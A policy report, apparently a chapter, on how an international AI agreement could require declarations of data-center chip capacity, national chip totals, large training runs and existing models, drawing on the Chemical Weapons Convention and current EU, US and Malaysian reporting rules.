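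| Rule or proposal | Line as written | H100-equivalents | Power | Who files | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | More than 16 H100-equivalents, in one place or linked | 16 | 16 kW | States | Researchers' draft with no legal force |
| EU energy reporting | Over 500 kW of installed computing equipment | 500 | 0.5 MW | Owners and operators | In force |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Capacity thresholds | Varies with the chips used | Set by capacity | Operators | Proposed |
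| H.R. 9183 | Over 50 MW for the whole site | 50,000 | 50 MW | Operators | Introduced, in committee |
| US Commerce Department, 2024 | Over 10^20 FLOP/s, linked at over 300 Gbit/s | 101,000 | 100 MW | Whoever acquires, develops or comes into possession of the cluster | Never final; executive order repealed |

The conversions from power are upper estimates for sites full of H100s. If cooling and other equipment took a fifth of the electricity at a 50 MW site, the rest would run 40,000 chips rather than 50,000. If the chips did twice as much work per watt as an H100, the same site would have about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

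The highest threshold in the table is more than 6,000 times the lowest, mainly because the rules have different purposes. The EU wants information about energy use, while BIS wanted information about the most advanced developers. The draft treaty is meant to stop large-scale training outside monitored sites. It sets its limit at 16 chips because that many would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the treaty bans training. The limit also reflects the view that very few private individuals own more than 16 H100s, and that a still lower limit would be increasingly hard to enforce.

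A building with two eight-chip H100 servers would be exactly at the draft's limit. A third server would put it over, as would a single rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips.

H.R. 9183 has the best chance of becoming law among the unfinished rules, though not soon. It was introduced in June 2026 and was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Democrats wrote the bill and take control of the House in January 2027. H.R. 9340 uses a different threshold, 100 MW, but it concerns who pays for grid upgrades and does not require reports on AI. The House passed that bill 417 to 3 in September, but Senate Democrats blocked it. U.S. guidance from May 2025 uses a lower threshold, calling for extra review of data centers of 10 MW or more, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds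 AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Advanced Computing Integrated*.

### Declaring at a tenth of the inspection level

For Schedule 2 chemicals, the CWC sets the inspection threshold at ten times the declaration threshold. The same ratio can be applied to computing by treating each existing line as an inspection threshold and requiring declarations at a tenth of it. The results below also show the largest number of sites worldwide that each line could cover. To calculate this maximum, we divide the total number of advanced AI chips by the line, treating each chip as one H100. The total is 20.2 million, according to a count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten.

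| Line, used for inspections | A tenth of it, used for declarations | Most sites open to inspection | Most sites declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP/s (101,000 chips) | 10,100 chips, or 10 MW | 200 | 2,000 |
| 50 MW (50,000 chips) | 5,000 chips, or 5 MW | 400 | 4,000 |
| 500 kW (500 chips) | 50 chips, or 50 kW | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| 16 chips | 1.6 chips, or 1.6 kW | 1.2 million | 10 million |

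The real numbers must be much lower, because many sites have far more chips than the minimum, which leaves fewer for other sites. For example, if half of the world's chips were in sites averaging 200,000 each, there would be about 50 of those sites. Epoch has located facilities with 15% of all chips, or about 3 million, and no more than 30 of those facilities can be above the 10^20 line.

For smaller sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These figures include data centers that do no AI work, but the count above 10 MW is probably too low because it misses many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. Several hundred AI sites above 10 MW seems a fair guess for 2026. The EU's 500 kW threshold falls between the two sizes, so if every country adopted it, between about a thousand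 and 30,000 data centers would report, most of them probably not AI sites. The draft treaty's threshold is lower than both sizes and could plausibly produce tens of thousands of declarants.

Fewer firms than sites would have to declare. BIS estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. The remaining 4.5 million belong to Chinese owners, smaller companies and unknown parties. Those chips are enough for at most 44 owners to have a site above 101,000 chips, or about 450 to have one above 10,000. The large companies that Epoch identified would add to these totals.

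A declaration threshold near 10,000 chips and an inspection threshold near 100,000 therefore look manageable. A list of several hundred AI sites worldwide would be short by the OPCW's standards, since India alone lists about that many chemical facilities. The declaration threshold is also close to the smallest size at which outsiders can reliably find a data center in satellite images. However, a site just below it would go undeclared and could still complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about 23 days at half its peak speed.

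The tenfold ratio would work badly for the draft treaty because it would lower the declaration threshold to two chips. The draft instead has a single threshold, as the CWC does for most organic chemical sites, and every cluster above it must be both declared and monitored. Other proposals have wider gaps between their thresholds than the CWC. Two that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would regulate clusters from 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP/s (about 100 or 1,000 H100s) and prohibit them at 100 times those levels.

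States could also start with a high threshold and lower it in stages. The draft treaty's commentary describes a version in which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents must be declared within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 within the following 30 days. This would allow time to build up verification staff, but it would also give owners of smaller clusters time to hide them.

Any of these numbers will need revision. BIS planned to update its own thresholds, partly to limit how many companies they would cover. Under the draft treaty, the head of the international agency could change the cluster size immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's 15-member council approved it.

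## Declaring installed computing capacity and national totals

In the form below, the operator declares each site above the threshold and each chip owner counts its own chips, as described earlier. The EU collects data on the energy use of data centers, the United States plans to, and Malaysia is preparing a law that would also count imported chips. None of these schemes produces a full inventory of AI hardware, so the form is a design suggestion.

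### The form, field by field

| Field | Why it is needed | Who holds the figure | Would a range do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site code, address and buildings | Inspectors must be able to find the site | Operator | No |
| Building's owner, operator, chip owners and their parent companies | Sites under common control count together | Each firm, for itself | No |
| Installed AI chips, by model and number | They set the limit on how much computing the site can do | Chip owner | No |
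| Network: largest group of chips on fast links, and speed of links leaving the site | It determines which chips can train a model together | Chip owner | Yes |
| Rated power, and power used each month | Both figures provide a check on the chip count | Operator | For rated power |
| Chips in storage, by model, with arrival dates | Owners can install them later or ship them elsewhere | Chip owner | No |
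| Chips removed, by model, with destination | They may still work at another site | Chip owner | No |
| Planned additions of chips and power, by quarter | Inspectors need warning of growth | Chip owner and operator | Yes |

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets Schedule 3 sites report production in ranges, some with an upper limit ten times the lower one. A range that wide would make a chip count nearly useless. A site that reported having between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s could take anywhere from just over two days to 23 days to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP with the chips at half their peak speed. Ten such sites could have anywhere from 100,000 to a million chips in total.

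Power figures cannot replace the chip count. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* cites Nvidia's ratings of 700 watts for the H100 and 1,000 watts for the newer B200, so 10 MW could supply about 14,300 H100s or 10,000 B200s. Chips also often draw less than their rated power. But power figures can expose an impossible entry. For example, a site that declares 20,000 B200s but has 10 MW for all its computing equipment cannot be running them all at full power.

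The operator should also declare any electricity it generates itself. About half of the data-center capacity planned in Texas will be at sites with their own generation, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). The utility's meter would not measure some or all of the power those sites use.

The network entry matters because small sites can work together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several sites of around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. It also describes an arrangement that would prevent this, in which 128 chips have fast links to one another but their outside connection can carry only a model's text output, not the much larger flow of data needed for training. Owners could declare link speeds as ranges, without handing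 over a wiring diagram, and inspectors could still tell this arrangement from one that allows joint training, provided the boundaries of the ranges match the link speeds in the rules.

The form has a separate field for chips in storage because a list of installed chips would miss any that were never unpacked. In November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, described a scheme that such a list could miss, in which some parties rented space in local data centers, imported chips and later re-exported them (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Owners often install chips well after importing them, so the arrival date helps to distinguish a late installation from a shipment that was only passing through.

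Removals of chips need more attention than reductions get in the chemical regime, where a state doesn't have to report a cut in planned output. A chemical is gone once a factory uses it up, but a chip removed from one data center can be installed in another. Serial numbers would show whether a chip reported as scrapped had reappeared elsewhere. Owners could keep lists of the serial numbers on site for inspectors, which would make the yearly filing much shorter.

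### From site entries to national totals

The national totals should follow a simple balance for each model of chip:

Chips at the end of the year = chips at the start + made + imported − exported − retired

A chip would count as retired only once its owner had destroyed or permanently disabled it. "Import" and "export" could mean physical movement across a border, as in the chemical guidelines. The National Authority should keep a separate balance for each chip model and convert to H100-equivalents only at the end, since newer chips are faster.

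Here is a hypothetical country that makes no chips, uses only H100s and requires a site entry above 10,000 of them.

| Entry for 2027 | H100s |
|---|---|
| Held at the start of the year | 40,000 |
| Made | 0 |
| Imported | 25,000 |
| Exported | 3,000 |
| Retired | 2,000 |
| Held at the end of the year | 60,000 |
| Of these, at the two declared sites, including storage | 50,000 |
| Held elsewhere | 10,000 |

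No site entry covers the last 10,000 chips. They might be in a thousand university and company server rooms, or in two linked sites of 5,000 each that train one model. The National Authority can't tell which from the totals, but it can work out how many chips it has yet to locate, and a sudden rise in that number would be a reason to question importers.

This works only if the totals come from different records than the site entries. A National Authority that only added up its site forms would get 50,000 and see nothing missing. It needs reports from importers, distributors and owners below the threshold, like those India's National Authority collects for chemicals.

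In Virginia, the largest electricity seller's records probably capture a lot of data-center demand that a list of sites misses. Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* describes a Harvard-led study that found 142 very large data centers in the state and estimated that they use about 15% of the electricity sold there. Dominion Energy, the largest seller, estimates that data centers bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The comparison is rough because the two percentages are of different totals and the study included only large facilities that the researchers could verify.

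The weak point of the balance is its opening count. If the country really had 45,000 chips at the start and hid 5,000 of them, it could leave the same 5,000 out of every later count and its figures would still add up. Only outside records, such as a manufacturer's sales, could expose the omission. Scher and Thiergart would therefore either confirm the first self-reported count with physical inspections or begin by monitoring the factories, and then track the chips. They expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers, partly because few companies make the chips. If they are right, the national totals deserve at least as much effort as the site entries.

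### What governments already collect or plan to collect

In the EU, operators of data centers above a size threshold must report their energy performance and sustainability indicators. Subodha Kumar of Temple University explains in TechTarget's *Regulation watch* that the European Commission is also preparing a rating scheme and a minimum standard. He expects operators to report measures including water use and power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a facility's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. He also recommends tracking carbon intensity, renewable energy and energy reuse. None of these measures is a count of chips, but PUE would help with a capacity declaration because it can be used to calculate the computing equipment's share of a site's power. For example, at a site that draws 50 MW with a PUE of 1.25, the computing equipment uses 40 MW.

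The United States has been slower to collect such data. The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) tried a pilot with 50 data-center buildings in 2018 and concluded that it would need a good list of sites and the industry's cooperation, according to its *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021). In 2024 the agency used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency mines but halted the survey after two mining companies sued, according to CNA's *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*.

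The agency moved more cautiously in 2026. In March, EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state, and the area of Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies that operate data centers. Each company had to provide information on only one site, a limitation that Senator Warren's office (2026) criticized. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that April, EIA (2026) listed the topics:

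- yearly electricity use and on-site generation
- type of data center, year of construction and floor area
- PUE and "server metrics"
- cooling systems

The letter does not define "server metrics" or mention AI chips. The agency asked each location only some of the questions and planned pilots in at least three more states before a mandatory national survey.

The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November. The survey would run every year from 2027 and cover data centers with at least 1 MW of capacity for computing equipment, an estimated 1,400 respondents. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would count as a data center, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no list of questions in the notice and no statement that answering would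 be compulsory.

Since 1 MW is enough for roughly 1,000 H100s, the survey would cover facilities well below a declaration threshold of 10,000 chips. Its respondents could also answer a few more questions about hardware. *Information is Power* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, recommends that Congress make reporting mandatory and require separate electricity figures for different parts of a facility. Separate figures for AI servers would be especially useful for checking chip counts.

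Utilities will provide a second set of American data. 商傳媒 reports that Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on 1 December, which requires the Energy Information Administration to add computing sites to its existing Form 861. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) explains that utilities would report their electricity sales to data centers separately. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has also approved a plan for utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads.

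Malaysia's plan comes closest to a capacity declaration. On 12 November Johari said that a law would require data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs) they import. GPUs include Nvidia's AI chips. The government also wants to know each site's location, its operator and the large cloud company behind it. By then 55 of the country's 117 approved data-center projects had opened. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes the government more cautiously as "considering" a law. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a data-center bill to Parliament in 2027.

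Johari later limited the duty to GPUs under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). That limit suits a government worried about smuggling, but it would not produce a national total of AI chips, because some hardware would be exempt and the count could change whenever the US revised its rules. Operators may also struggle to supply the data. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says that firms renting out data center space may know little about who ultimately uses the computing, and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators.

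All three schemes cover electricity, and the American and Malaysian schemes also cover features of the site. Only Malaysia's would require a count of AI chips, and Johari has not said whether operators must give models or serial numbers. Nobody yet collects figures for stored or retired chips, and neither the American nor the Malaysian plan mentions the links between chips. An energy agency has little reason to collect this information, so a computing agreement would need its own form or an extra page on an existing one.

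### Yearly, quarterly or after each large change

Suppose a site opens in January 2027 and adds 20,000 H100s a month until it is full, with 120,000, at the end of June. Its first report would be due nine months later under the Chemical Weapons Convention's yearly timetable.

With quarterly reports due 15 days after each quarter ends, the government would learn of the first 60,000 chips in mid-April 2027 and of all 120,000 in mid-July. If the owner instead had to give notice before switching on any addition of 10,000 chips or more, inspectors would learn of each month's batch before it was used, and sites that weren't growing would have nothing to report.

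If only notices were required, an owner could install 9,900 chips at a time and never report, so the threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents should apply to everything added since the last filing. A lack of notices could also mean either that nothing has changed or that the owner failed to report a change. A quarterly form, even a nil declaration, commits the owner to a specific statement that inspectors can check. The best arrangement is probably a short quarterly inventory, with advance notice whenever additions since the last one reach the threshold.

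Forecasts need looser rules because data-center plans are unreliable. Rystad Energy counts 300 gigawatts of announced US capacity for 2027–2030 but expects only 121 to be built in that period. Slow construction also delays nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects for 2027–28 beyond the planned year. A country that declared every announcement would report about two and a half times the future capacity it was likely to get.

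To show how firm the forecasts are, the form could require the stage of construction, the number of chips on order and the amount of power under contract. Virginia will require 14-year commitments for contracts signed from January, with collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. Malaysia plans to bill operators for power they reserve but don't use. Such costs give companies good reason not to reserve power for speculative projects. Owners should not be penalized for a wrong forecast, but adding chips without notice should be a breach.

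### The security objection

A database of every large AI site, with its chips and network links, would be valuable to thieves, saboteurs and foreign military planners. The addresses are probably the least sensitive part, at least for the biggest sites, since the Harvard-led researchers found the locations and building outlines of 403 very large American data centers without compulsory declarations. Chip models, network links and the locations of stored chips are harder to discover from outside.

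Kumar advises companies to separate information about their operations from sensitive details of how their systems are built. Under this approach, the capacity form could give the international body each site's address, chip count and power figures, while the National Authority kept the network entry and exact storage location for inspectors to see when they visited. Keeping the chip counts with the National Authority too would better protect them from leaks, but international staff could no longer compare a site's chips with its electricity use. They would have to rely on the National Authority, whose government might be cheating.

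Existing plans differ on who may see the data. The EIA would publish its survey results only as totals, whereas H.R. 9183 would put each site's environmental report online, apart from confidential commercial information. Malaysia's government could tell US authorities, if they asked, which data centers use the restricted chips, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026). A Chinese company renting computing in Malaysia might object to this disclosure more than to the declaration itself.

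## Declaring large training runs

A capacity declaration shows how much computing a site could do. A government would need a second declaration for each large training run to find out what a developer did with the chips. No law yet requires a full declaration of a training run. The EU comes closest, because developers must notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which developers they regulate, but neither state requires a filing about individual runs.

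### Before, during and after a run

The Schedule 2 system of forecasts, updates and later reports suits training runs, because developers have to plan them and reserve chips in advance. But a large run can start and finish within a month, so the developer should file declarations before each run, whenever its plans change, and soon after the run ends, rather than by annual deadlines.

The table shows a suggested design for such a form, filled in as a developer might for a hypothetical run in March 2027. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that it trains on.

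| Entry | Before the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | New general-purpose language model | Same |
| Site and chips | Site 014, 100,000 H100s | Same |
| Model size and training data | 500 billion parameters, 33 trillion tokens | Same |
| Number format | 16-bit | Same |
| Utilization (share of peak speed achieved) | 40% | 35% |
| Total computing | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
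| Dates | 1 to 30 March | 1 March to 3 April |
| Resulting model | None yet | Permanent code for the model |

The run ended four days late because the chips worked more slowly than planned. If the developer had reported the later date but still claimed 40% utilization, its figures would imply about 14% more computing than it declared, and the National Authority would have reason to ask about the difference.

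During the run, the developer would give notice if it added chips, moved work to another site or expected to exceed its forecast by more than a set margin. It should also report abandoning a run, because that could free 100,000 chips for other uses.

The purpose entry could use a few codes, such as "new general-purpose model", "further training of an existing model" and "specialized model". EU law mostly leaves out specialized models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of systems outside its rules for general-purpose models, including ones trained with 10^24 FLOP only to forecast the weather, transcribe speech or play chess. A run declaration should include specialized models above the threshold, because otherwise a developer could avoid declaring a general-purpose run by calling it a weather model.

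Developers would probably object most to the entries on model size and training data, which competitors would like to see. The National Authority could keep those figures and send only the total abroad.

### Counting the operations

The Commission accepts two methods of estimating a training run's FLOP. One starts from the model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. In the example, 6 operations × 500 billion parameters × 33 trillion tokens is about 10^26 operations. The formula is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and their developers should count only those. If a model uses a twentieth of its parameters for each token, counting all of them would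 overstate the total about twentyfold.

The other method starts from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is below 100% partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. The Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for an H100. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so 10^26 operations take about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

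The answer changes a lot with the utilization and the number format, since 8-bit numbers roughly double an H100's speed.

| Utilization | Days for 10^26 FLOP, 16-bit | Days for 10^26 FLOP, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39.0 | 19.5 |
| 40% | 29.3 | 14.6 |
| 50% | 23.4 | 11.7 |

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly halves training time but therefore leaves the total unchanged. If a developer trained with 8-bit numbers but put the chips' 16-bit speed into the hardware formula, it would report about half of its true total.

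An inspector who knew only that 100,000 H100s had been training for 29 days could not tell whether the run had crossed the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The total would be about 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilization with 16-bit numbers, but about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 50% utilization with 8-bit numbers.

One of the Commission's examples shows why a form should ask for both calculations. In it, an unnamed language model with one billion parameters took 370,000 hours of H100 time, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50% utilization. By the other formula, which uses parameters and training tokens, a dense model of that size would have needed about 110 trillion tokens to reach that total, three times as many as any other model on the Commission's list. More likely, the chips ran far below 50% utilization or some of the hours went to other work, so the hardware figure probably overstates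 the training compute by a wide margin.

Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%, as long as they document their assumptions. That margin is reasonable for deciding whether a model is near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though a developer could honestly report a figure just under the threshold when the true figure was almost 1.3 × 10^25. It is too loose for tracking how a large data center is used, because 30% of a 10^26 FLOP run is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for three more runs at the threshold.

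### What the EU, California and New York require

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties to assess and reduce it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the law as amended to July 2026. The guidelines tell developers to estimate the total before pre-training, the first large stage of training, in which the model learns its general abilities. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring the total and notify the Commission later if it grows past the threshold.

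If the developer of the 29-day run settled its plans on the day the run started, it could give notice two weeks later, when the run was nearly half finished.

A developer sends the EU notification to a dedicated mailbox at the Commission's AI Office, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The notification must give the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it. The guidelines don't mention the site, the chips or the dates. The Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, so one notification can cover several runs over several years. The notification is therefore about a model rather than a single run, even when it arrives before training starts.

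A developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk, but the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. In a recital to the AI Act, the European Union (2024) explains that early notice is especially useful for models that developers plan to release openly, because the rules may be harder to enforce after release.

Under the guidelines, firms should give notice when they train a model "with a view to placing the model on the market", meaning the EU market. A developer that trained a model only for its own government, or only to sell outside Europe, would seem to have no duty to notify. A treaty meant to reassure rival governments would have to cover those runs.

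California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not require companies to tell the state when they start a training run.

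New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law but also requires large developers to register.

| Law | Line | Filing about a run | Filing about a model | Filing about the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Notification, sometimes before training starts | None based on the line |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | None | Public report on release | Safety framework and risk summaries from large developers |
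| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | None | Similar to California's | Similar, plus registration of large developers |

It is unclear how many developers have notified the Commission. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* confirms that the AI Office has received information from developers since August 2025 but does not give the number of notifications. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

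Public filings give a rough idea of compliance. EU law also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, found many summaries missing when the Commission's new powers took effect. Later that month the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries nor joined informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their additional duties. If dozens of companies fail to publish summaries that anyone can check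 for online, the Commission should not assume that every developer has sent its confidential notification.

### Training that the thresholds miss or count oddly

The thresholds work best when one company trains one model from scratch in a single long run. Much of today's training is different. In reinforcement learning, for example, which usually follows pre-training, the model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well it did.

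Suppose a developer pre-trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP and stays below the EU's threshold. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempted answers, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Generating the answers takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the extra training takes 6 × 10^23. The total is 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model crosses the threshold only after pre-training, the run that looked most important, has ended.

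The Commission's counting rules seem to cover this case. Developers must count the computing used to generate private training data, even for samples they throw away. They may leave out failed experiments and the training of reward models, which score the attempts. Those exclusions make sense for judging a model's abilities, but a run declaration would need to include large failed experiments too, because they occupy chips that someone else has to account for. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training but warn that agreements may later need to concentrate on what comes after it, or on running finished models.

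Distillation leaves a larger gap. A developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a "parent", and the student can acquire much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the computing. The Commission does not count the parent's training toward the student's total. For example, training a 70-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If a 500-billion-parameter parent generated 2 trillion of those tokens privately, that adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is then 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold even if training the parent took 10^26. A declaration could address this simply by listing the other models that produced the training data.

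Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, raises the question of who should file when one company modifies another's model. In the EU, the company making the changes generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computing. If the original took 10^26 FLOP, the company could use up to about 3.3 × 10^25 without taking on those duties, which is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 for a new model. If it neither knew the original total nor could estimate it, the limit would drop to a third of that threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24, so the company would benefit from knowing the total.

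California's definition has the opposite problem, because it counts the original training run together with any later changes. It could be read to mean that a small company making a minor change to a very large model has developed a very large model itself. For a run declaration, it would be simpler to count only the new computing and have the company name the model it started from. Anyone who used more than 10^25 FLOP of new computing would file, whoever trained the original model.

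The rules need to count all the computing used to train a model, across sites and dates. If a developer divided the 29-day run equally among five sites with 20,000 H100s each, every site would perform only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American states' threshold, even though the model's total would exceed it. A developer could also stay below the threshold by pausing training for a month and calling the second half a new run. Both the EU and California add up the computing for a model, so neither method should work there. A declaration should likewise give the model's total, and it should list each site's share so that the National Authority can compare that share with the chips at the site.

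A developer's newest model can also take less computing to train than its last one. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. If a new model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, its developer could release it in California without the report that the law requires for larger models, although the law would still cover the developer because of its earlier model.

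The CWC's three-year rule for Schedule 2 sites could be adapted to training runs. A developer with a run above 10^26 FLOP in the past three years would also have to list its smaller runs.

### Computing, capability or company size

The basic objection to all these thresholds is that the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do, which is what governments care about. Efficient methods need less computing to reach the same capability, and a developer can use a great deal of computing and still produce a poor model. The Commission itself calls training computing "an imperfect proxy". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that even reliable proof that a run stayed under a limit does not establish that the limit addresses the danger, and it leaves that question to separate research.

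Under EU law, the test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that they do, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Under the European Union's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024), it must consider the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data, among other things. When there is no FLOP figure, it can use the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training instead.

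A capability test would be a poor trigger for the first declaration, however. Nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer can forecast its performance from smaller models, but an inspector would find the forecast hard to dispute. The EU's test also changes as other companies improve their models, so a developer might have to judge its rivals' work before knowing whether to file.

Company-level triggers avoid arguments about whether one model is separate from another. AIAL found, for instance, that OpenAI had published a training-content summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and could not tell whether Sol was based on Luna and so needed no summary of its own. If the duty fell on OpenAI as a company, OpenAI would have to list both models. A company also decides how to guard its models and use them internally, and those decisions matter for safety whatever the size of its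 latest training run.

But California's measure of company size, revenue, would work badly in a treaty. A military laboratory may have no revenue, and a new company can raise enough money for a very large run before it sells anything. Spending on computing would be a better measure, although governments would have to agree on how to value chips that a company already owns.

The main argument for keeping FLOP as the trigger is that developers have to plan their computing before training, so they can estimate the total in advance. The EU relies on this reasoning for early notification. Other firms, such as the cloud provider that supplied the chips, also have records of the computing. The measure's weaknesses matter less for a declaration than for a ban, because the developer of a harmless model that exceeds the threshold only has to file some paperwork.

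The 10^25 threshold will still need updating, and the Commission can change it without a new act of Parliament. Its Joint Research Centre published an outside study of the question, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarizes a press report on an internal note, the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the other systemic-risk criteria. The Commission therefore seemed more interested in adjusting the threshold than in replacing it.

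A combination of two thresholds looks best for a treaty. Every developer would declare training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and those that had exceeded 10^26 in the past three years would also declare runs above 10^24. This would cover models distilled from larger ones and successors that needed less training. Declarations under the lower threshold would have to use a short form, because 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization can perform 10^24 operations in about seven hours. A large developer could have hundreds of such runs a year, so it should be allowed to report them in one quarterly list, grouped by model.

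## Declaring existing models and where their weights are stored

Any agreement on AI would start after developers had trained many powerful models, and a duty to declare new training runs would not cover those. A developer could keep using and building on its older models. It could also train a new model in secret and, if inspectors found it, claim that it was an old one. A one-time declaration of existing models removes that excuse. After the deadline, any large model that was not on the initial list and did not come from a declared run would be evidence of a breach.

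The CWC requires a one-time declaration of this kind for weapons, separate from its industry reports. Under Article III, a state that joins must declare where it keeps any chemical weapons, with a detailed inventory. It must also declare every chemical weapons production facility it has had since the start of 1946, including closed ones, and any weapons it has transferred or received since then. Inspectors can use this history to compare what a state made with what it says remains. An AI declaration would need to go back only to 2022, since probably no developer trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP before then. Developers could list every model above that threshold, including those they have deleted.

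### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, after a chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Other states hosted their destruction, and the OPCW verified that Syria had destroyed all 27 production facilities it had declared. But inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration, even though Syria amended it repeatedly. Of the 26 problems they had reported since 2014, 19 were still open in May 2026, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

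Some weapons may never have appeared in the declaration. OPCW (2024) explained that others did, but that inspectors could not verify what became of them. Both problems would arise with AI models. A developer could leave a model off its declaration, or it could declare the model and claim to have deleted every copy, but be unable to prove it.

In 2020 other member states gave Syria 90 days to declare everything it had, but it completed none of the steps they asked for. They suspended several of its rights in the organization in 2021, but progress came only after the Assad government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities let inspectors in. In March 2026 OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reported that at least two of the sites inspectors had visited could be declarable. By late May the number was at least four, and the OPCW had information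 on more than 100 possible sites beyond the 26 that Syria had declared. Inspectors also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets that month, some of the type that hit Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

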